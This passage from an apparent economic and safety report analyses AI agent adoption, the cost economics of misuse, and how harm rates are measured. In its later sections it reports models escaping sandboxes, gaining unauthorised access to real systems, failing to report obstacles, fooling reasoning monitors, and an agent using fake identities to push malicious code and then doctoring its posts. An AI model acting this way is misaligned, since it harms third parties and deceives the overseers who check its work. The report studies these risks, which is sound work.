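| Codex users who used a skill that week | 5.4% (March 2026) | 26.6% (June 2026) | Johnston and colleagues |
| Unattended run that only 1 in 1,000 Claude Code runs exceeded | under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | over 45 minutes (January 2026) | Anthropic |
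| Agent workdays per human workday among OpenAI's researchers | below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | OpenAI |

The growth in unattended work is mostly in the longest runs. The median run of Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling. New users tend to give an agent small jobs and approve each action.

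Dividing the total hours a person's agents run in a day by 24 gives the average number active at once. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours, an average of about 0.1 agents active at once. At the 99th percentile, they ran for about 71 hours, an average of about three. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at once in the week that Johnston and colleagues examined. A forecast based on the average user would miss most of the growth, which comes from a small number of people running many agents.

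Agents act on other systems through connectors, many of which follow a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, counts 11,174 connectors with at least one tool that changes something rather than only reading or analysing it. Just 528 of these connectors were downloaded a total of 11.9 million times in the year to October 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of how many agents there are, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly, but the ability to act is clearly common.

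Most companies have been slow to connect agents to their own systems. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 9% of weekly users at typical firms use plugins, which can give an agent access to company data and tools. At leading firms the figure is 21%, and at OpenAI it is 95%.

### When an agent costs less than a person

Let c be the price of one attempt by an agent, v the cost of checking the result, s the chance that the agent succeeds unaided, and W the cost of having a person do the task. If a person takes over whenever the agent fails, delegating costs c + v + (1 − s)W on average. Delegation saves money when

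c < sW − v.

OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For a three-hour task normally done by someone who costs $60 an hour, with half an hour of checking, delegating at March's success rate saves money on average if an attempt costs less than $11.40. At October's rate, the threshold is $52.80. For this task, the higher success rate increased the incentive to delegate as much as a 4.6-fold cut in the price of an attempt would have.

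If checking takes a full hour, delegating in March would not have saved money even with free tokens. These thresholds are only illustrative, since a failed attempt may still save a person some time and an undetected mistake may cost far more than W.

Lower prices also lead companies to use agents for work that nobody does at present, such as searching every customer call for complaints. If the result is worth 20 cents a call, a company will use an agent once the price falls below 20 cents. But it can't afford to have a person check each result, because one minute of a $60-an-hour employee's time costs $1. Very cheap AI therefore mostly adds tasks that no person reviews individually. The stakes are usually low, but a mistake can cost much more than 20 cents, for example if the agent can also issue refunds.

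For the heaviest users, computing is already a large expense. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median and 90th-percentile figures come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, both above most salaries. A price cut matters far more to a company considering agents on this scale than to an occasional user with a flat-rate subscription.

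### How much of the growth price explains

If the price of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5.3 a year, five months of falling prices raise use by 42% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 115% at an elasticity of 1.1. The number of Codex users rose by more than 400%. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, falling prices would account for about a fifth of that growth at the lower elasticity and just under half at the higher one. This estimate is crude because the elasticities describe tokens rather than people. OpenAI also opened Codex to free accounts when it launched a Mac app, so for those users the price fell to zero just as the product became easier to use.

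OpenAI's staff offer a better test, because the company doesn't limit their use and an extra task costs them little. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median researcher's monthly output tokens still rose more than 50-fold, and the median legal employee's rose 13-fold. In functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from near zero in January to about 20% in early April, then to 75% within a month. Falling prices can hardly explain this. Johnston and colleagues point to better tools, and note that OpenAI was also training staff and encouraging every department to use Codex.

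They argue that use depends on whether agents can reach the relevant files, what managers expect, and who reviews the output. If only the model mattered, they argue, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan similarly argue that the pace of AI's effects in general will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

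Reliability limits adoption too, though how much depends on the kind of work. The testing organisation METR measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. The models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

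Results from real work are also weaker than benchmark results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google, requiring 80% success. The benchmarks implied a task length of 26.7 hours on 1 September, while the company data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam discusses the objection that some of this gap may arise because real requests include impossible tasks. Errors in METR's human timings are unlikely to explain the gap, which is more than 100-fold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a large systematic error could move METR's estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

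Anthropic's data suggest the opposite problem, that users give agents less freedom than the models can handle. Both can be true, since people use Claude Code mostly for programming, where results are easy to test. If habit is what limits use, it can jump within weeks without a change in price, as it did among OpenAI's lawyers. Cheaper tokens help overcome poor reliability mainly when an agent can make many attempts and an automatic test can pick out one that works.

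### Permissions, interacting agents and shared failures

Exposure grows faster than the number of agents when each agent can do more. An agent that can both read customer files and send email can leak the files, which it couldn't do with only one of those permissions. Five permissions make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. Most pairs are harmless, but granting the tenth permission adds nine new ones to consider.

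People also require manual approval less often as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%.

Shared standards such as MCP reduce the work of connecting systems. Linking every pair of 100 systems separately takes 4,950 connections, but linking each system to a common standard takes only 100. *The Headless Firm*, written by founders of a company that builds infrastructure for agents, argues that checking then becomes the main cost, which grows with the number of tasks. Checks on a single agent's output can reuse the same tests, but checks that several agents' work fits together are harder to standardise. These combined checks matter because one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. If ten agents work in sequence and each is right 99% of the time, the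 final result is right only about 90% of the time.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given month. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail in a typical month. If a single flaw causes all the failures, all 1,000 agents fail at once in about one month out of 100, and none fail in the other months. The average is ten failures a month in both cases, so expected harm is the same if harm is proportional to the number of failures.

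Total harm often rises faster than the number of simultaneous failures, because a thousand at once can overwhelm the people and backup systems that would easily handle ten. If m simultaneous failures do m^1.5 times as much harm as one, the expected monthly harm from the shared flaw equals that of 316 single failures instead of ten. Doubling the number of agents then multiplies that harm by 2.8, whereas the harm from independent failures only doubles. The exponent of 1.5 is arbitrary, and real agents fall between sharing every failure and failing independently because they have different instructions, tools and inputs.

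A shared model or platform can also make failures easier to stop. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that its training runs used. No company could shut down copies of an open-weight model running on other people's machines.

### Coding work and human review

Other factors make exposure grow more slowly than the number of agents. Anthropic classified almost a million tool calls, which are actions by an agent such as editing a file or sending a message. Nearly half were for software engineering, where people can test a change before releasing it and often reverse it afterwards. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats the 73%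 figure as an upper bound because its classifier often detected human involvement where there was none.

The 0.8% is the share of individual actions that are irreversible, so an agent that takes 100 actions to finish a job would take 0.8 irreversible ones on average. These are probably concentrated in jobs such as writing to customers. People who use agents to code are not always experts. OpenAI found that more than a quarter of the work that employees in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding, and many of these employees may be unable to judge the result.

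Human review also becomes harder as agents do more. In Anthropic's data, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many are still watching even when they don't approve each action. OpenAI's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that their agents completed successfully. But with 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a researcher who did nothing else could watch less than a third of the agents' work as it happened.

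Exposure can grow much faster or more slowly than the number of actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a million actions include 8,000 irreversible ones. If people are involved in 73% of those, as in the whole sample, 2,160 happen without human involvement. If the number of actions then triples as agents move into finance and customer service, and the irreversible share doubles while human involvement falls to 67%, that figure rises 7.3-fold, to 15,840. If the number of actions triples because of routine coding instead, and the irreversible share halves while human involvement stays at 73%, it rises by only 50%, to 3,240.

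## Estimating the effect on attempted misuse

Cheaper AI increases attempted misuse most where AI makes up much of the attacker's cost, as it can in bulk fraud, and least where materials, skill or intent are scarce. Agencies in several countries reported more AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, although nobody has counted the attempts. Falling list prices were probably not the main cause of the reported increase. Criminals also gained a free attack tool, better open-weight models and stolen access to commercial ones.

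### When an attempt pays

A criminal who wants money gains from an attempt, on average, if

p × G > C,

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain and C is the cost. The cost includes labour, AI, servers and accounts, the fees of whoever launders the money, and the risk of prison. One attempt here means one try against one target, so a person who aims an agent at 1,000 companies makes 1,000 attempts.

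Let s be AI's share of the cost. If the price of AI falls by a factor k, the cost of an attempt changes by a factor of

1 − s + s/k.

If AI is 5% of the cost of attempting misuse, a tenfold cut in AI's price lowers the total cost by 4.5%. If AI is 80% of the cost, the total falls by 72%. Even if AI were free, the total would fall only by AI's share of it.

A fraud that costs $10 to attempt and brings in $1,000 when it works breaks even if 1% of attempts succeed. After a tenfold cut in the price of AI, the break-even rate drops to 0.96% if AI made up 5% of the original cost, and to 0.28% if it made up 80%. In the 80% case, fraudsters can profitably target people who are more than three times as hard to fool.

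The number of additional attempts depends on how many such people there are and how many criminals are willing to try. The elasticity of attempts with respect to their total cost would describe this response, but there is no good measurement of it for cybercrime. The table uses an assumed elasticity of 1 and illustrative cost shares.

| Kind of misuse | Main limits | AI's share of cost | Cost of an attempt after a tenfold price cut | Number of attempts |
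|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk fraud | finding and persuading victims | 80% | −72% | +257% |
| Intrusion into computer systems | skilled labour, turning access into money | 30% | −27% | +37% |
| Rare, high-consequence misuse | materials, skill, intent | 5% | −4.5% | +5% |

Each successive price cut has less effect. In the bulk fraud row, AI makes up only 29% of the remaining cost after the tenfold cut, so another tenfold cut would save 26%, compared with 72% for the first. A forecast that assumes the same response to every price cut will overstate misuse once AI is a minor expense.

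### Bulk fraud

Spam shows how sensitive bulk crime is to the cost of an attempt. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and tracked about 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. The emails led to 28 sales worth about $2,700, or roughly $8 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the network's operators were running the campaign themselves. An advertiser who hired a sender instead would reportedly have paid a little under $80 per million emails and lost about 90% of that money. If the price had been ten times lower, the advertiser would have roughly broken even.

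Victims can lose far more than attackers earn. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers about $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Attackers' earnings are therefore a poor guide to the harm that extra attempts cause.

Sending a message was already almost free before generative AI, but persuading someone still took a person's time. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that scammers use an absurd story on purpose, because corresponding with each person who replies takes hours and they want to hear only from people who are likely to pay. If a model can carry on the correspondence for a few cents, scammers have less reason to deter skeptical people, and many more people become worth pursuing.

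An early experiment found that AI could also match people at writing phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who got a personalised email produced entirely by AI, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails from human experts, compared with 12% for a generic email. The researchers estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. With about 25 people in each group, the AI's true rate could have been 20 percentage points higher or lower than the experts'. The models are also two years old, so the study is better evidence of when AI caught up with human writers than of today's success rates.

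Fraud involves more than writing, however. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, which had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Such an operation also needs ways to receive and move stolen money, which cheaper tokens don't provide.

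AI's share of the cost can be small even in an operation that uses it for several tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian influence campaign in Latin America that set up a fake research centre and recruited local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The recruits themselves wrote much of what the centre published, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Cheaper AI would have saved this campaign little unless its operators had replaced the recruits with a model.

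### Intrusion

Breaking into an organisation's computers used to take a skilled person's time, but agents can now do much of the work. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to find one. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

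When AI replaces labour, the cost of an attempt can fall by much more than AI's original share of that cost. Suppose an intrusion takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time, and an agent then becomes able to do it for $50 of computing and $50 of supervision. The cost falls by 95%, to $100. If the price of computing later falls tenfold, the cost drops to $55. That price cut saves the attacker $45 per intrusion, compared with $1,900 from the better capability, but it still matters to someone attacking thousands of targets.

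ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the bureau's latest warning, points out that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. They also have to sell the stolen data or extort the victim. If each successful intrusion takes a week of negotiation, a gang of five can't make use of a thousand intrusions, however little each one costs. The gang can sell access to other criminals, but they face similar limits.

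### Rare, high-consequence misuse

The price of AI hardly matters to someone trying to build a weapon capable of mass casualties. If the project costs $100,000 and uses $500 of AI, a tenfold cut in the price of AI lowers the total by 0.45%. The condition p × G > C also describes this attacker poorly, because the gain isn't money and the attacker may not fear punishment.

The number of attempts depends mostly on how many people intend such harm and can obtain the materials and skill. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in its 2026 annual review (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. That judgement concerns cyberattacks, but there is no obvious reason why cheap tokens would make people want to kill.

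AI could still raise this risk by supplying skills an attacker lacks, depending on what a model can do and who can use it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) lists biological misuse and conventional weapons development among the seven kinds of misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so they show that people attempt such misuse but not how often.

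### Wider access and higher performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of an efficiency gain. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets people who already had access reach a higher level with the same computing power. Developers with the most computing power will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and it will spread to others as it gets cheaper. The delay gives developers and governments some time to prepare.

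The price trends give a rough idea of how long it takes before a group can afford an attack. Suppose an attack needs $10,000 of computing when the best model first becomes capable of it, and a criminal group can spend $100. If the price of that capability falls by a factor of 5.3 a year, as on GPQA Diamond, the group can afford the attack after 2.8 years. At Epoch AI's factor of 13, it takes 1.8 years. The wait could be shorter still because prices fall fastest when a capability is new, and stolen access could let the group attack immediately.

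Most of the misuse reported in 2026 looks like the access effect. Only one of the cases Anthropic described involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and in that case people were copying a model's abilities. However, Anthropic launched Fable 5 only in July, so people had little time to misuse it. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui said that attackers were doing well enough with older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

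The performance effect was visible in tests by December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK AI Security Institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The test result can't explain the autumn attacks if the attackers used older models, but it indicates what they may be able to afford in a year or two.

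### Reports from autumn 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining agent software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC thought attackers could now work faster, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and run many attacks cheaply. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness among those exploited, and thought standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It did not publish a count of the attacks.

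The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (An executive order requires American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI".) The warning described campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world, but gave no number of incidents. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

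The best monthly figures come from Japan, where companies must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission published preliminary counts in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent data leaks caused by unauthorised access. The daily rates below are calculated from its monthly totals.

| Month, 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting over 100,000 people | Reports with unknown number affected |
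|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 45 | 197 |

The daily rate of reports rose fivefold between September and the first half of October. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, gives a total of 2,094 reports in six and a half months, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. It says many of the breaches are "thought" to involve AI, but the commission's figures don't separate those from the rest.

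About 260 million people's records leaked over the period, roughly twice Japan's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that this total counts many people more than once and leaves out breaches at financial and telecommunications firms.

### Why reports are a poor count of attempts

The Japanese figures count breaches, so they leave out every attempt that failed. They are the product of four quantities:

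reports = attempts × success rate × share of breaches discovered × reports per breach.

If the last three each rose by 50% between September and October, attempts would have risen by only about 50%, even though reports rose fivefold.

Reports per breach could have risen much more than that, because many companies store their customers' data with the same outside suppliers. When someone breaks into a supplier, the commission may receive a report from the supplier and another from each affected client. A survey by MM Research Institute found that breaches at suppliers of cloud-based business services stayed below 10 a month until the summer, then reached 52 in November, about a fifth of the breaches it counted that month. One of these, an attack on the company Plaid on 13 November, affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If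 they all filed reports, that attack alone would produce more reports than the whole country filed between April and mid-October.

Changes in reporting are unlikely to explain the whole rise. The survey's count of breaches at suppliers also rose more than fivefold, and the NCSC and the FBI saw more AI-assisted attacks outside Japan. But the Japanese figures are much stronger evidence that there were many more breaches than that attempts increased fivefold.

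AI-driven attacks are also often easy to spot because they send a rapid burst of requests. The FBI has published telltale signs of one popular tool, so investigators will now recognise AI in attacks they would previously have attributed to a person. Both factors raise the recorded number of AI-assisted attacks even if the actual number stays the same. This bias could reverse, since attackers can disguise their tools and the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

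Official assessments of misuse can take time to form. By 3 November, British officials had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. Attackers could have switched to AI tools without increasing total exploitation, but the agency may also have needed those weeks to receive and analyse incident reports.

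AI companies' threat reports cover only misuse on their own services, so they miss criminals who run open-weight models on rented servers. Even if total misuse is unchanged, OpenAI will find less of it if better monitoring drives misusers from ChatGPT to an open-weight model, and will probably find more if it doubles its investigations team. A company could publish more useful figures by checking a random sample of conversations every month with the same method and reporting the share that were misuse attempts.

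### Separating price from other causes

Prices fell too gradually to explain a fivefold jump in attempts between September and October. At Epoch AI's thirteenfold yearly rate, the price of a given capability falls by 19% in a month. Even if AI were 80% of an attacker's cost, the cost of an attempt would fall by only 15%. That jump would then require an elasticity of about 10, far above anything economists have measured for AI. A small price fall could have a large effect if many attackers were just short of break-even, but nothing in the evidence suggests they were.

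A new tool, ARTEX, fits the timing better. It is an open-source program that uses language models to automate most stages of an intrusion. Its developer released it in July 2026, and criminals were misusing it by August, before the rise the NCSC observed from September. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), reported that some attackers using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It also reported that the tool lets people with little technical expertise attack many targets at once. In the cost model, ARTEX mainly reduces labour costs, so it can make attempts much cheaper even when token prices stay the same.

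The developer removed the tool from its original site on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available, and it continued to spread. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate security testers, and someone may use one panel to launch a single attack or thousands. The count is therefore evidence of how widely the tool spread, but not of how many attempts people made with it.

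Better open-weight models are another cause of attempted misuse. These models have spread partly because hosting them has become cheaper, but criminals may care more that no company monitors their use. Low prices also make safeguards less effective, because an attacker can cheaply try again after a refusal.

List prices have little effect on criminals who use stolen access. Someone using another person's account pays nothing for tokens, whether the supplier charges $50 per million or $5. An illegal reseller's customers do pay, but their price depends on how much stolen access is for sale as well as on the official price. Raising the list price would mostly affect honest customers, and cutting it would give these criminals little they didn't already have.

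The timing doesn't entirely rule out price as a cause. OpenAI cut Luna's price shortly before the rise, and average prices on OpenRouter fell steeply during it. Price also limits how widely a tool like ARTEX can be used, because each run consumes tokens. An attacker who pays 50 cents a target instead of $50 can try every company in a directory rather than choosing targets carefully. Falling prices are therefore more likely to have enlarged the autumn's attacks than to have started them.

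### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can buy the same cheap AI as attackers. In September, software makers were already issuing fixes at record rates, while attacks had not risen comparably. The Linux project, which maintains a widely used operating system, later fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. A software maker also pays for a fix once and can then protect every customer, an economy of scale that attacks lack. In Heiding and colleagues' study, a commercially available model detected well over 90% of the phishing emails with few false alarms.

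Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent can check whether a break-in worked, but a defender's agent often has no clear sign of success. Attackers also lose little when an attempt fails, while a defender's faulty fix can shut down the system it was supposed to protect, so someone has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defence struggles to keep pace.

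The cost model leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an attacker and a defender each spend $100 on AI to find a flaw. The attacker then spends $25 to exploit it, and the defender spends $400 on staff time to test and install a fix. If the price of AI falls tenfold, the attacker's total cost falls by 72%, from $125 to $35, but the defender's falls by only 18%, from $500 to $410, because most of it is staff time.

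Recent events support this. Johnson reports that widespread installation of fixes for flaws found by AI appears to have partly caused a series of outages in the United States. The weaknesses attackers exploited in the autumn were also familiar, and their victims could have fixed many of them earlier. Finding new flaws with AI doesn't help an organisation that hasn't dealt with its old ones.

Defenders' prospects may improve once they have worked through that backlog. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth. More than 100 signatories of an open letter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window" to prepare, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Attackers seem to be gaining more now,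 but the evidence is officials' judgement and a few months of incidents, since neither side publishes its costs.

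## Measuring harm per use and how fast it is falling

Newer AI models fail less often than older ones on most of the tests that developers repeat across models, and in some cases the failure rate is more than 90% lower. A few kinds of failure have become more common. There is much less data on failure rates in real use, and the best of it shows falls of 65% to 80% after a targeted fix. These rates all measure bad behaviour rather than harm, and most apply to one kind of use under one set of conditions.

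### Tests, samples of real use and incident reports

In a laboratory test, researchers give each new model the same set of tasks and count its failures, so tests are the best source for comparing models. But a test misses any situation its designers didn't think of. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security exercises. Its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour that severe, because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

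A company can also check a sample of its customers' conversations. This captures the actual mix of uses and the effect of every safeguard, but it misses anything the detector fails to flag and anything that happens after the conversation ends. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed its most worrying incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

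Incident reports describe real events and how severe they were. They leave out events that nobody noticed or disclosed, and they rarely state how many uses went well.

The incident rate Anthropic measured depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises and found three incidents across six runs, or one run in 23,500. That search had missed a fourth incident, so Anthropic widened it to 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other logs. An automated filter passed 9.2 million of these to a Claude model, which found no other incident as severe. Including the fourth incident, the total was seven runs in 481 million, or one in 69 million. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of one incident, the model involved, Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

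The 80% figure applies to one unusual situation, and the one-in-69-million figure mostly reflects how rarely that situation arose. Neither figure is a rate for Anthropic's customers, who use the models for different work and with more safeguards.

### Replies to people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the clearest figures covering both tests and real use. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 people per 100 million users. It worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the replies, then compared the updated GPT-5 with the 15 August 2025 version.

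The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 77% to 91% on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. Non-compliant replies therefore fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%. The table compares this drop with OpenAI's estimate of the drop in real use.

| Kind of conversation | Share of messages | Compliant replies on hard tests | Fall in non-compliant replies, tests | Fall in non-compliant replies, real use |
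|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.05% | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.01% | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.03% | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The two measures give similar results for suicide but not for psychosis and mania. If failures in real conversations about psychosis had fallen by the same proportion as on the test, 11% of the earlier failures would have remained, but about 35% did.

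The fall took about ten weeks, but converting it into a yearly rate would be wrong because it came from one concentrated project on one problem. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so the figures for real use may reflect changes to the whole service rather than the model alone.

These conversations are so rare that small detection errors can distort the figures for real use. If five messages in 10,000 show signs of suicidal thinking and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 100 ordinary messages for every five that show those signs. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

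OpenAI published the relative fall in non-compliant replies in real use but not the rate itself. Readers can use that figure to compare harm per use before and after the update, assuming the harm from each non-compliant reply stayed the same, but they can't use it to count those replies. Nobody has measured how many of them led to an injury or a death.

### Agents tested repeatedly

Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep the agents from affecting other systems. In November 2026, Anthropic reported results from a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both that article and Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos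 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) report that Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding software flaws.

That is a fall of 92%, but it exaggerates the trend. Opus 5.5, released in September, had already reached 3.3%, so the rate barely changed between September and November. The comparison also starts from an unusually bad model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls an outlier on tests of the behaviours behind its incidents.

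An earlier series shows a similar fall. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rate at which models used improper workarounds while operating a computer's graphical interface. When the models were instructed not to, the rate was 31.6% for Opus 4.6, 20.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The rate may differ for customers who leave out such instructions.

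Other failures have become more common. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. These omissions can make a mistake more harmful, because the person checking the result doesn't know anything went wrong. OpenAI added instructions to its agent Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, so the rate depends on the product as well as the model.

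Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similarly mixed results. In long conversations, the model handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. As an agent, it refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic compared, and it helped with legitimate and ambiguous security work most often. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so customers would see fewer harmful results. The model may still be safer for offices concerned about accidents while also being more useful to criminals.

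### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated network. It had turned off the developers' anti-hacking filters and left internet access on so that agents could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

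UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent running on Mythos 5 that tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project to complete its exercise. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success.

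UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, it counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs overall. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in 21% of its runs, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%.

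The interval is too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions for reusing them. Later agents found and used these, so misbehavior in one run made misbehavior in others more likely.

The 21% also depends heavily on how UK AISI set up the exercise. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete without going beyond its scope. Nobody told the agents to leave real people alone, and there was no live monitoring. UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

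### Replaying the incident

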